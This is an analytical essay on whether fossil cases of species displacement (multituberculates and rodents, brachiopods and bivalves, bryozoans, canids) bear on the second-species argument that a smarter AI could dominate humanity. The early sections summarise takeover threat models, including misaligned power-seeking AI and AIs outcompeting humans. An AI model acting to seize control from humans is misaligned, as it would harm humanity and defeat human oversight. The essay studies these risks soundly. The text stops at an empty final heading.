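# Whether biological fitness advantages resemble the advantage of general intelligence

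## The argument and the two kinds of advantage

The second-species argument is one of the standard arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. The fate of the world's gorillas now depends mostly on people, and the usual explanation is that people think better than gorillas do. If people build machines that think better than they do, humanity's fate could likewise depend on those machines.

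Humans are only one example of a newcomer with an advantage over the species already living in a place. Many others have had better teeth, a more efficient metabolism, or seeds that travel further. Some writers on both sides of the AI risk debate count those newcomers as evidence too. Whether they are right to do so depends on whether an advantage in teeth or metabolism is the same kind of advantage as being able to learn and plan.

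### The second-species argument

The research group AI Impacts lays the argument out in four steps in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (an existential risk is a danger of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects):

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they are better at thinking and at coordinating.
2. If another "species" turns up that is better than humans at these things, it will dominate humans in the same way.
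3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. So AI will dominate humans.

A separate entry, AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, mentions only cognitive abilities in the first step and reaches a bleaker conclusion, that humans lose control over the future and the future loses most of its value. A critic can grant that humans dominate and still doubt that individual cleverness is the reason, since people also talk to one another and store what they learn in books and tools. Adding coordination to the first step answers part of that objection, but it also makes the human advantage less like a property of one brain.

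The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argues that humans owe their dominant position to capabilities that other animals' brains lack. A machine that surpassed humans in general intelligence could become extremely powerful, and the fate of humankind would then depend on it as the fate of the gorillas depends on humans. Unlike the gorillas, he adds, humans get to make the first move. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, quotes a line from a preview of the book: "Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but we have cleverer brains." The line separates physical advantages from cognitive ones and treats the cognitive ones as more important. Bostrom explains why more clearly in 2015 remarks that AI Impacts reproduces. He said that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to switch humanity off but did not, because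 humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the gorilla problem. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes it as whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" among substantially more intelligent machines. *The Control Problem*, an introduction to the subject by the futurist think tank Transpolitica, says humans currently hold off gorillas, elephants and tigers through technology, strength of numbers and cunning. Of these three, only cunning is clearly a matter of outthinking the other animal.

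The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave a longer version of the argument in 2020, in *AGI safety from first principles*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do a wide range of intellectual work. Ngo's premises are that people will build AIs much better than humans at using general cognitive skills to understand the world; that these AIs will be autonomous and pursue long-term, large-scale goals; that these goals will by default be misaligned, or at odds with what people want; and that such AIs would gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination. He is most confident of the first premise and least confident of the second, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. He also thinks that intelligence was not enough for human success, and that people would have got nowhere without a "relentless drive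 to survive and thrive".

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the comparison as a backdrop to a more detailed argument. He argues that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for transforming the world, so building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire", and that chimpanzees, given the choice, should have been careful about building humans. He calls this suggestive but far from airtight. One of his reservations is that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. He adds that human control over other species has limits, and that intelligence may not best explain the control humans do have, since a single uneducated person without help would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. His most important reservation is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution,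 whereas humans can steer much of how AI develops. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise (AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans) and one conclusion ("That's scary"). He still does not think the logic airtight, but he likes it as an intuition pump, a way to make the worry easy to grasp.

People still make this argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind people's opinions on AI risk, found six chains of argument, from four speakers, in which a gap in intelligence makes AI uncontrollable.

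### Why other newcomers come into it

The second step of the argument generalises from one clear case. We need more cases to know how often a more capable newcomer ruins the incumbents, meaning the species already present.

Freitas-Groff looks for reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to a new one to supply a starting probability, and base rates, which are the frequencies of an outcome within such a set. He has a good reason to include other species. Most arguments about AI risk are about intelligence in general or sudden jumps in capability, so if they are sound, they should yield predictions about animals that we can check. Besides humans, he considers great apes, primates and invasive mammals. Invasive mammals may be no more intelligent than native species, but they bring abilities that are new to the ecosystem. He also mentions cyanobacteria, which may have set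 off a near-global glaciation, and burrowing worms, which may have finished off the Ediacaran fauna, an early group of mostly soft-bodied organisms.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that AIs could become like an invasive species and out-compete humans. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that natural selection operates on systems that compete and vary, that AIs may come to do both, and that those pursuing their own interests with little regard for humans may be better at persisting. If that is right, an AI could have both the advantage of intelligence, because it can plan, and the advantage of fitness, because its traits help its lineage spread whether or not it plans to.

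Sceptics about AI risk read the same record differently. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that superior intelligence does not decide extinctions. In the Late Devonian, roughly 370 million years ago, the rapid diversification of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. They also argue that species form a web of mutual dependence with no top or bottom, and that natural selection is very likely to produce cooperation between them. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* likewise offers mutualism, a relationship in which both sides gain, as one way for AGI and humans to coexist. The Devonian case does count against the idea that intelligence is what matters, but it is hard to take comfort from, because mindless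 newcomers probably helped to wipe out most existing species.

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) treats general intelligence as one survival strategy among many, and a barely tested one. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000. But Klotz measures how long a species with a given trait survives, while the second-species argument concerns what happens to the species around it. Both claims could be true, since a species could wipe out its rivals and then itself.

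The opposite view, that brains are a special case, appears in *A response to the Richards et al.'s The Illusion of AI's*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Ordinary species have different strengths and weaknesses, and these often balance out. A modest lead in intelligence would balance out too: humans who were 5%, or even 500%, more intelligent than rhinos probably could not have pushed rhinos toward extinction. It took a much larger gap. (No scale exists on which to read those percentages, so they illustrate the claim and do not support it.)

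If biological advantages resemble the advantage of intelligence, each incumbent that survived the arrival of a better-equipped rival is a small piece of evidence that humans would survive the arrival of AI, and there are a great many such incumbents. Incumbents that died out are evidence against human survival, but they would have to be very common to outweigh the survivors. The choice of cases can affect the result more than anything else. Freitas-Groff divides the human toll on other species by eight when he counts all the great apes as comparable newcomers, and by 450 when he counts all the primates.

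If the two kinds of advantage are not alike, however, those survivals are weak evidence either way. A rodent may have outlasted a competitor with better teeth, but humans can learn little from that about facing a competitor that can study them and make plans. Discarding the wider record removes a reason for comfort, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. The estimate then rests on the single human case and on direct arguments about AI, which may be strong or weak.

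Freitas-Groff acknowledged that disease, predation and over-harvesting, which drive extinctions in nature, may have nothing to do with AGI. He set this worry aside, arguing that all of these are cases of a species expanding into an ecosystem without regard to its neighbours, which a superhuman AGI might also do. That describes the shared outcome, but it is a weaker reason to use the frequency of such extinctions as a base rate for AGI, because two processes can have the same outcome at very different rates.

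### The terms of the comparison

*Fitness* is expected success in surviving and reproducing, relative to rivals and to an environment. The huge canines of sabre-toothed cats, one of Klotz's examples, were an advantage while large prey was plentiful and a disadvantage when it declined. The *selection coefficient*, *s*, measures a fitness difference as the proportional difference in reproductive rate between a variant and its rival. If the variant leaves 102 offspring for every 100 that the rival leaves, then 102/100 = 1 + *s*, and *s* is 0.02.

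A *niche* is the range of conditions and resources in which a species can maintain itself. The koala's niche, for instance, is limited to about where eucalyptus trees grow. A *trade-off* is a gain in one ability that reduces performance in another. For example, the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its resting energy, and according to one hypothesis that Klotz reports, human ancestors offset this energy use with a smaller gut.

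A *clade* is an ancestral species together with all its descendants. Rodents, for example, are a clade that includes mice, squirrels and beavers. A clade survives as long as any one of its species does, so "the rodents survived" is a much weaker statement than "this species of rodent survived". This difference matters when counting survivors, because humans are a species. Below, *incumbent* can refer to either a species or a clade.

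An *agent* is a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on its goals. Carlsmith's example is a person who wants to be in New York and so buys a ticket, checks when the flight leaves and gets up early to pack. Russell calls the agent the central technical concept in AI. At least in principle, an intelligent system need not be an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities without pursuing any goal in the world.

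*General intelligence* is the ability to achieve goals across many different environments, including unfamiliar ones. People evolved in Africa and now live in tundra and on remote islands because they could work out clothing, shelter and navigation, whereas a bat's echolocation, however refined, is useful for only a few things. This definition is close to one that Klotz takes from earlier work on machine intelligence and then rejects, arguing that intelligence is a judgement about behaviour in a particular situation rather than a property of the mind itself.

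If general intelligence means success at goals in any environment, it carries over to new environments by definition, and the first step of the second-species argument becomes close to a truism. Carlsmith avoids this by using "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and he says explicitly that he does not mean "achieving objectives". Whether creatures with more of those abilities achieve their goals in more environments is then an empirical question.

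### Four questions

The likeness between the two kinds of advantage turns on four things.

Advantages can differ in how they work. Teeth act directly on food, while a plan acts through whatever body, tools and allies the planner has. Two advantages that raise fitness by the same amount might still affect the neighbours quite differently.

How far does it carry over? A newcomer that wins in one habitat and loses in the next leaves the incumbents somewhere to live.

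The speed of an advantage matters because incumbents with enough time can move away, change their habits or evolve a defence. Freitas-Groff assumes that a superhuman AGI would move faster than humans do, and he rescales his ten-year and fifty-year estimates to account for this.

The comparison depends partly on whether the holder of the advantage plans and has goals. Carlsmith contrasts an AI that seeks power with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up or contain but is not *trying* to spread. An invasive rat or a fast-growing weed falls somewhere between the two, and where it falls affects how much evidence its record provides about AI.

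## How teeth, metabolism and dispersal give an advantage

A better jaw harms a rival species indirectly. An animal that bites harder can open seeds faster, or open seeds it couldn't eat before, so it raises more young than animals with weaker jaws. Animals with the better jaw become common and leave fewer seeds for the rival, which needs the same ones. Any of these steps can fail. The seeds may be soft, something other than food may limit breeding, or the rival may eat something else. Palaeontologists can often measure the first step from bones and the last from counts of fossils, but they mostly have to infer the steps in between.

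### Feeding

Multituberculates were mammals that looked much like rodents. They lasted more than 130 million years, survived the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, and reached their greatest diversity soon afterwards, in the early Paleocene. They then declined as rodents spread, and were extinct by the end of the Eocene. The usual explanation is that rodents outcompeted them. For a long time, the evidence for this was that multituberculate diversity fell as rodent diversity rose, and that the two groups seem to have had similar diets, sizes and habitats.

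Jablonski (2017) points out in *Approaches to Macroevolution* that when two groups' diversity curves cross, a decline that began before the competitor arrived would refute the competition explanation, but a decline that began afterwards doesn't confirm it. A change in climate could produce the same curves.

Adams, Rayfield and colleagues (2019), in *Functional tests of the competitive exclusion hypothesis for multituberculate extinction*, tested whether rodent skulls performed better than a multituberculate's. They built digital skulls from CT scans of one multituberculate, the Late Cretaceous *Kryptobaatar dashzevegi*, and four living rodents (the grey squirrel, guinea pig, brown rat and house mouse). Their main method, finite-element analysis, divides a shape into a mesh of small pieces and calculates the stress in each piece under load. The team applied the estimated pull of each jaw muscle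 and calculated the bite force and the stress in the bone. They expected the rodents to do better, with less stress, a stronger bite and more resistance to bending and twisting.

Only the bite results matched expectations. Mechanical efficiency, which is bite force divided by total muscle force, was 23 to 28% higher in the rodents' lower jaws than in *Kryptobaatar*'s. In the models of the cranium, the rest of the skull, it was 14 to 42% higher. Bite force corrected for body mass was also higher in all four rodents, at both the incisors and the back molars. The guinea pig was closest to *Kryptobaatar*, but *Kryptobaatar* still scored 13% lower at the incisors and 19% lower at the molars.

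The rodents were not generally stronger than *Kryptobaatar*. Mouse and rat skulls were under more stress than *Kryptobaatar*'s, and only the guinea pig's was under consistently less. The squirrel's snout resisted bending and twisting better than *Kryptobaatar*'s, while the mouse and rat snouts did so less well. The lower jaws differed little.

Jaw mechanics can explain this mixed result. A jaw is a lever that turns on a hinge. Moving the muscle's attachment further from the hinge increases the force at the tooth, but in an ideal lever it reduces the tooth's speed by the same factor. If a change in leverage gave 25% more bite force, the jaw would close at 1/1.25, or 80%, of its former speed for the same muscle contraction. *Kryptobaatar* may have needed the speed. Its teeth are as complex as those of living omnivores that eat mostly animals, and Adams and colleagues suggest that it caught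 small, fast prey such as insects.

The rodents have more jaw muscle relative to bone than *Kryptobaatar*, which gives them a harder bite but puts more stress on the skull. The harder bite would not be worth the extra stress if the bone came close to failing, but all five species stayed well below the limits at which bone yields, roughly 130 megapascals in tension and 180 in compression. *Kryptobaatar*'s spare strength was therefore probably of little use to it.

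The advantage of a harder bite depended on the food. Animals usually wear down the husk of a hard seed with many bites, so extra force mainly saves time, though it also opens some seeds that were previously too hard. In the late Paleocene and early Eocene, when multituberculates were declining fastest, forests were drying out. Soft seeds and fruits were becoming scarce, and hard, dry seeds more common. The same jaw would have been less of an advantage in a wetter forest. The 23 to 28% figure measures how well a jaw converts muscle force into bite force. It should not be read as a selection coefficient, because the number of extra offspring depended on the food and is unknown.

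Adams and colleagues call their support for the competition story tentative, with good reason. *Kryptobaatar* lived 10 to 35 million years before the multituberculates that met rodents, and multituberculate jaws may have improved in that time. It probably also ate more animal food than early rodents did, so it poorly represents their closest competitors. Plant-eating multituberculates would make a better test, but well-preserved skulls are rare. The jaw muscles are reconstructions, and the models leave out tooth shape, although a sharp cusp concentrates force better than a blunt one. The study also compares one species with four, so a difference between clades is hard to distinguish from a trait peculiar to *Kryptobaatar*.

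A separate problem is that living rodents have had almost 60 million years to improve. In the earliest rodents, the main chewing muscle didn't yet extend onto the snout. Studies of living species put the gain from this later extension at about 5% for incisor biting in squirrel-like rodents and 10 to 20% for molar biting in guinea-pig-like ones. Without those gains, *Kryptobaatar* would still be mostly behind, so the rodents' extra time to improve is a weaker objection than it seems.

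Even if rodents drove multituberculates out, jaws may have been only part of the reason. Other researchers have suggested that rodents had longer pregnancies and larger newborns, or that they could run for longer when new predators were spreading.

### Metabolism

Brachiopods are two-shelled animals that resemble clams but are not closely related to them. They were among the most common animals on the Palaeozoic sea floor, but today bivalves, the group that includes clams and mussels, are far more diverse. One explanation is that bivalves have a higher metabolic rate, meaning they use more energy in a given time. An animal can use that extra energy to grow or move, but it needs more food, so a high metabolic rate is an advantage only where there is enough to eat.

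HeritageDaily's *Counting calories in the fossil record* (2014) reports on research led by the Stanford palaeontologist Jonathan Payne. A brachiopod has much less flesh than a bivalve with a shell of about the same size, so counting shells exaggerates how much of the Palaeozoic food supply went to brachiopods. The two groups used similar amounts of food at the time, and the bivalves' intake has since grown about a hundredfold. Payne thinks bivalves can't have managed this by displacing brachiopods. If the two groups began roughly level, taking all the brachiopods' food would only have doubled the bivalves' intake, and the remaining fiftyfold increase must have come from elsewhere. *Metabolic rise of bivalves independent of brachiopod diversity decline*, by Payne, Heim and colleagues, draws this conclusion from body sizes for 3,981 fossil genera.

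Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023) asked in *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods* whether brachiopods did worse when there were more bivalves. They gathered 179,030 bivalve and 153,011 brachiopod fossil occurrences, each a record of a genus at a particular place and age, and estimated how often new genera arose and old ones disappeared. They then corrected the Permian to Jurassic records in detail and tested which factors correlated with those rates. The factors included the diversity of each group, the diversity of predators, sea temperature, seawater chemistry and the break-up of the continents.

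If bivalves were outcompeting brachiopods, more bivalve genera should have meant fewer new brachiopod genera or more extinctions among existing ones. New genera of both groups appeared more slowly when bivalve diversity was high. A shared cause explains this better than competition does, because both groups had bursts of new genera just after mass extinctions, when diversity was low, and the link with bivalve diversity disappeared in the quieter intervals.

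Guo and colleagues instead attribute the switch to the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago. The brachiopods' extinction rate was almost double the bivalves', and several entire brachiopod orders disappeared. The orders that survived or arose afterwards showed no long decline. By the Middle to Late Jurassic they were as diverse as they had been in the Permian.

Physiology may still have mattered. The sea became extremely hot after the extinction, and bivalves began to diversify at once, while brachiopods rebounded about two million years later and diversified mainly as the water cooled. Living brachiopods also seem more sensitive to warming than bivalves, though the data are sparse. On this account the bivalves had a real advantage, but it didn't harm the brachiopods, which would have suffered just as much from the heat in a sea with no bivalves.

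An older account by Steele-Petrovic gives competition a larger role. It argued that filter-feeding bivalves reached the emptied habitats earlier and faster, then kept brachiopods from coming back. Under this effect, which biologists call incumbency, a group keeps its place because it arrived first, whether or not it is the better competitor. Guo and colleagues agree that bivalves spread quickly. However, brachiopods diversified again in the Triassic and in the Middle Jurassic while surrounded by bivalves, which seems hard to explain if bivalves were shutting them out.

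Brachiopods and bivalves do sometimes compete. In cage experiments that Guo and colleagues cite, mussels increased the death rate of brachiopods, especially when predators were absent. But chance largely determines which species settles on a given patch, and in some parts of today's ocean brachiopods are much more abundant than bivalves.

The study's model leaves out seawater oxygen and acidity because there are no long, continuous records of either, and the team couldn't test whether brachiopods lost their preferred habitats. Counts of genera are also a coarse way to detect competition between individual animals. The biggest gap is that the study doesn't explain why brachiopods failed to match the bivalves' rapid diversification in the Cretaceous and Cenozoic, which accounts for much of the difference between the two groups today. The results make a long displacement between the Permian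 and the Jurassic unlikely, but they are less conclusive about later periods.

This makes it harder to use biological newcomers as a reference class. Brachiopods lost most of their diversity but are still alive, so one could count them either as incumbents that a better-equipped rival ruined or as incumbents that survived one. If Guo and colleagues are right, neither description fits. Bivalves also weren't newcomers, since both groups date from the Cambrian. A case should count for or against survival only once there is evidence that the incumbent and the rival actually competed.

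### Dispersal

A species can lose every direct contest and still persist, provided that it reaches empty places quickly enough. The competition-colonisation model shows how.

In this model, two species live in a landscape of many identical sites, each with room for one species. Species 1 is the stronger competitor, and its colonists displace species 2 from any site where they land. Colonists of species 2 can settle only on empty sites. The two species hold fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the sites. Deaths empty each occupied site at the same rate, *m*, whichever species holds it. The colonisation rates *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the numbers of colonists that a site held by each species sends out per year. Colonists land on sites at random.

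Species 1 can ignore species 2, so its share changes according to

d*p*₁/d*t* = *c*₁*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) − *mp*₁

and settles at *p*₁ = 1 − *m*/*c*₁. Species 2 loses sites through deaths and also through evictions:

d*p*₂/d*t* = *c*₂*p*₂(1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂) − *mp*₂ − *c*₁*p*₁*p*₂

When species 2 is rare, it spreads if *c*₂(1 − *p*₁) is greater than *m* + *c*₁*p*₁. Putting in the settled value of *p*₁ turns the left side into *c*₂*m*/*c*₁ and the right side into *c*₁. So the weaker competitor persists if

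*c*₂ > *c*₁²/*m*

Suppose that *c*₁ = 0.2 and *m* = 0.1. Species 1 then holds 1 − 0.1/0.2, or half, of the sites, and species 2 needs a colonisation rate above 0.04/0.1 = 0.4 to persist. If *c*₂ is 0.6, species 2 ends up with one sixth of the sites, leaving a third empty. It holds each site for five years on average, because deaths and evictions each remove it at a rate of 0.1 per year. In five years it sends out three colonists from that site, and on average one lands on an empty site. This replaces the site it loses, so its share stays constant.

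Species 2 survives in this way but loses most of its range. On its own it would have held 1 − 0.1/0.6, or five sixths, of the landscape, and the stronger competitor has taken four fifths of that. If we recorded only whether species 2 went extinct, we would count it as a survivor and miss this loss.

Species 2's position is also fragile. If *c*₁ rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the threshold for species 2 rises to 0.625, just above its actual rate of 0.6. Species 2 then dies out, even though species 1 fills only 60% of the sites. If half of the sites are destroyed instead, species 1 dies out. Half of its colonists now land where nothing can live, so even when every remaining site is open, its colonization rate is only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which just matches its death rate. Species 2, no longer displaced by species 1, expands from one sixth of the original sites to one third.

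The result depends heavily on the assumption that species 1 evicts species 2 immediately. If residents could never be evicted, species 2 would fill five sixths of the sites and species 1 could not establish itself, because colonising the remaining sixth at a rate of 0.2 would not make up for its deaths. Real species fall between these extremes, and real sites differ. The result also depends on a trade-off in which the better fighter spreads more slowly. A newcomer that could both evict residents and spread at a rate of 0.6 would raise the threshold to 3.6, which species 2 could not realistically reach.

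### From individual contests to clades

Bryozoans are small colonial animals, and many kinds grow as crusts on shells and rocks. Where two crusts meet, one often grows over the other, which generally kills the individuals underneath. The overgrowth can fossilise, so palaeontologists have a rare chance to see competition in the fossil record and tell which colony won.

In *Interspecific interactions through 2 million years*, Liow, Di Martino and colleagues (2016) recorded 7,088 such contests on 751 encrusted shells from New Zealand. All the colonies were cheilostomes, an order of bryozoans. Some species consistently won and others consistently lost, and only three clearly changed their share of wins over time. The team found no correlation between winning and abundance in any time interval, which suggests that winning contests did not make a species common. Their colony counts are only a rough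 guide to true abundance, but one might have expected a strong effect to show up in this many contests.

The same question arises between whole clades. Earlier studies of living and fossil colonies found that cheilostomes routinely grow over cyclostomes, another order of encrusting bryozoans. Cyclostomes were once the more diverse order, but cheilostomes are now. Biologists have long treated this as a classic case of one clade displacing another, and unlike the rodent and brachiopod cases, it includes direct evidence of which clade wins when the two compete.

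Lidgard, Di Martino and colleagues (2021), in *When fossil clades 'compete'*, tested whether local success explains global success. They compiled 40,190 fossil occurrences from the past 150 million years. For each period they estimated the shares of cheilostome and cyclostome species in local assemblages, and the global rates at which each clade's genera arose and died out. Cheilostomes became the majority in the average local assemblage roughly 85 to 75 million years ago, and overtook cyclostomes in number of genera worldwide roughly 77 to 69 million years ago. Those dates fit the idea that local success preceded global success.

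The statistical test did not support it. Lidgard and colleagues used Granger causality, a notion from economics under which one series of measurements causes another if its past values help to predict the other's future values. They compared the local proportions with four global rates, the origination and extinction rates of each clade. In all four comparisons, the model with no relationship did best.

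The global rates of origination and extinction did not look like displacement either. If cheilostomes were displacing cyclostomes, a rise in new cheilostome genera should have led to fewer new cyclostome genera or more cyclostome extinctions, and the team found neither. The clearest link was between the two clades' extinction rates, which seemed to influence each other. The data favoured a model with this link over one with no link by a factor of about four, which is moderate support, and the best estimate was that the two rates rose together. Cheilostomes had been producing new genera faster than cyclostomes well before they became the local majority. Despite the contests they lost, cyclostomes have had no sustained decline in global diversity while cheilostomes continued to diversify.

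Overgrowth may still matter. The data contain too few counts of actual overgrowths between the two clades, so the share of species in an assemblage serves as a rather indirect measure of competitive success. The time series are also short, with 33 geological stages. Lidgard and colleagues still think it plausible that contests influence which species live where and, indirectly, how fast genera arise and die out, although they couldn't detect this even with more than twice the data of earlier bryozoan studies. They also suggest that differences in reproduction or in how larvae settle could help a species avoid contests it would lose. Weaker competitors escape in the same kind of way in the competition-colonisation model, though nobody has shown that the model's equations describe cyclostomes.

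A clade's fate depends on how often its species split and how often they die out, and neither rate need change with the fitness of individual animals. Jablonski gives the example of predation, which lowers the fitness of prey but can make their species more likely to split. A close partnership between two species can benefit every individual involved and still raise the risk of extinction, because each species depends on the other.

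A poor disperser tends to live in isolated populations, which can become separate species, but it also tends to have a small range, which makes extinction more likely. Jablonski argues that many traits raise speciation and extinction rates together like this. A clade with high rates of both is volatile and more likely to die out by chance. The standard model, in which species split and die out at random, gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose two clades start with ten species each, and each has equal rates of splitting and extinction, so that neither is expected to grow. If both rates are 0.1 per species per million years, the chance that the whole clade is extinct after 20 million years is about 2%. If both are 0.5, it is about 39%.

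Balisi and Van Valkenburgh (2020), in *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades*, looked for a conflict between what benefits a species and what benefits its clade in the dog family. Canids arose in North America about 40 million years ago and produced three subfamilies, one of which survives. The team used 3,708 fossil occurrences and classed 32 of 132 species as large hypercarnivores, which weighed roughly 20 kg or more and ate mostly meat. Meat is rich in energy and easy to digest, and a larger animal can range more widely, but large prey is harder to find and more dangerous to attack.

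To test whether large hypercarnivores were more likely to go extinct, they split the fossil record into 17 time slices and compared the canids that survived each one with those that did not. In 16 of the 17, size and diet made no significant difference to survival. Overall, large hypercarnivores went extinct at about the same rate as other canids.

Balisi and Van Valkenburgh conclude that large-bodied hypercarnivory was "a liability to clades, but not to species". Each canid subfamily began with small animals that ate a mixed diet, and over time its species became larger and more carnivorous. In the two extinct subfamilies, extinctions increased after the lineages leading to large hypercarnivores appeared, and eventually species were dying out faster than new ones appeared. Balisi and Van Valkenburgh think the change is hard to reverse. A lineage that has lost the grinding surfaces of its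 teeth as the blades lengthened is unlikely to regain them, so its descendants have fewer ways to live. If each step toward eating more meat benefits the animals that take it, the clade can gradually lose its generalists.

The study's title overstates its evidence. Similar extinction rates show that the species were not worse off, but not that they benefited. The comparison may also hide a disadvantage, because the baseline group included small canids that ate little meat, and those species tended to be short-lived too. The evidence about clades comes from only two extinct subfamilies, and other carnivores may have contributed to their decline. Neither size nor meat-eating correlated with the rates at which canid species arose or died out, in any subfamily or in the family as a whole. A conflict between what is good for a canid and what is good for its clade is plausible but far from proved.

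The exception among the 17 time slices came at the end of the Pleistocene, about 11,000 years ago. The dire wolf and two other large meat-eating canids disappeared from North America, and mostly small foxes with more mixed diets remained. A simpler test, which only sorted species into large hypercarnivores and others, was not significant for this time slice. Balisi and Van Valkenburgh suspect that humans were responsible. Large carnivores began to decline millions of years earlier in Africa, where humans and their ancestors had lived for much longer, and a cause that acted on both continents at once would not explain the difference in timing.

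## How far an advantage carries over to new conditions

A harder bite helped the rodents more in a dry forest than in a wet one. Any fitness advantage can shrink or reverse when the food or temperature changes, whereas general intelligence should carry over to unfamiliar conditions.

Real organisms and agents may not fit that contrast. A mutation could help in almost every environment, and an agent that does well on every test could fail in conditions the tests didn't cover.

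### Adding up many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the broad definition of intelligence into a formula. In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the environment responds to that. They assume nothing about how the agent works inside, so it could be a program or a person pressing buttons. Its intelligence is

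Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

The agent is *π*, and Υ (upsilon) is its score. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including those involving chance, whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in environment *μ*, so it lies between 0 and 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description.

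Environments must be weighted somehow, since nobody can average evenly over infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter weighted them by simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. This weighting gives higher scores to agents that, on average, apply Occam's razor well.

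*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. The argument does have a gap. Occam's razor is a rule about what to believe, and it doesn't follow from preferring simple hypotheses that success in simple environments should count for more. An environment with a very short program might be one that no animal or AI will ever encounter.

Whether one type is "generally" better than another can depend on the weights. Suppose the shortest descriptions of environments A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, which gives them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The scores in this table are invented.

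| Type | A | B | C | Average with equal weights | Sum with simplicity weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The generalist wins easily when all environments have equal weight, but the specialist wins narrowly when simpler environments have more weight, because its one good environment is the simplest. Description lengths also depend on the programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages changes these lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable languages. But even a two-bit change can reverse the result here. If a different language made C the simplest environment and A the most complex, the generalist would win by 0.45 to 0.21.

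The weights matter only when there are reversals, meaning that the better type in one environment is the worse type in another. If one type did better in all three environments, any set of weights would favour it. Experiments can measure how common reversals are.

For a living lineage, the natural weight for each environment is how often the lineage meets it. Legg and Hutter's formula adds rewards across environments, whereas fitness compounds because offspring numbers multiply from one generation to the next. If a variant leaves 1.5 times as many offspring as its rival in one generation and 0.5 times as many in the next, the two are equal on average, but the variant ends up with only 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as many descendants. A lineage that leaves no offspring in one environment dies out, however well it did in the others.

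Learning is one reason to expect intelligence to carry over better than a strong jaw does. An agent that learns can improve after it arrives in a new forest, while a jaw's leverage stays the same. But learning takes time. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that soon earns 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1.0. After 100 turns the explorer has 36 points and the other agent has about 90. On those figures, the explorer doesn't catch up until turn 640.

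### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to show that no agent can be generally better than another. Suppose a learner has seen the bits 0, 0, 0 and must predict the next one. If all sequences are equally likely, half of those that start this way continue with a 0 and half with a 1, so any guess has an even chance of being right. This is true for sequences of any length and for any learner, however sophisticated. Every method of prediction therefore does equally well on average when all possible sequences are weighted equally.

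Almost all the problems in that average are noise. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2^(*n*−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter than *n* bits. So fewer than one string in 1,024 can be compressed by more than ten bits, and the rest have next to no pattern to learn. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to that structure. If so, one learner can be much better than another at nearly all real problems, even though all learners perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

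*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) collects similar theorems that don't rely on an average. They show that every learner fails at some task at which other learners succeed. The basic method is to take a learner that runs on a computer and build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what that learner predicts, which makes it wrong every time. But the sequence follows a definite rule, so another learner with that rule built in gets every bit right.

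Legg and Hutter give a less abstract example. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note, so a sensible player soon learns to say yes every time. In the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots the player for saying yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and survived.

No agent is best in every environment, and in that sense intelligence, like fitness, is relative to a set of environments. This gives an incumbent little protection, because the theorems allow a newcomer to outperform it in every environment either is likely to meet and lose only in environments designed to defeat the newcomer.

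### Microbes moved to new environments

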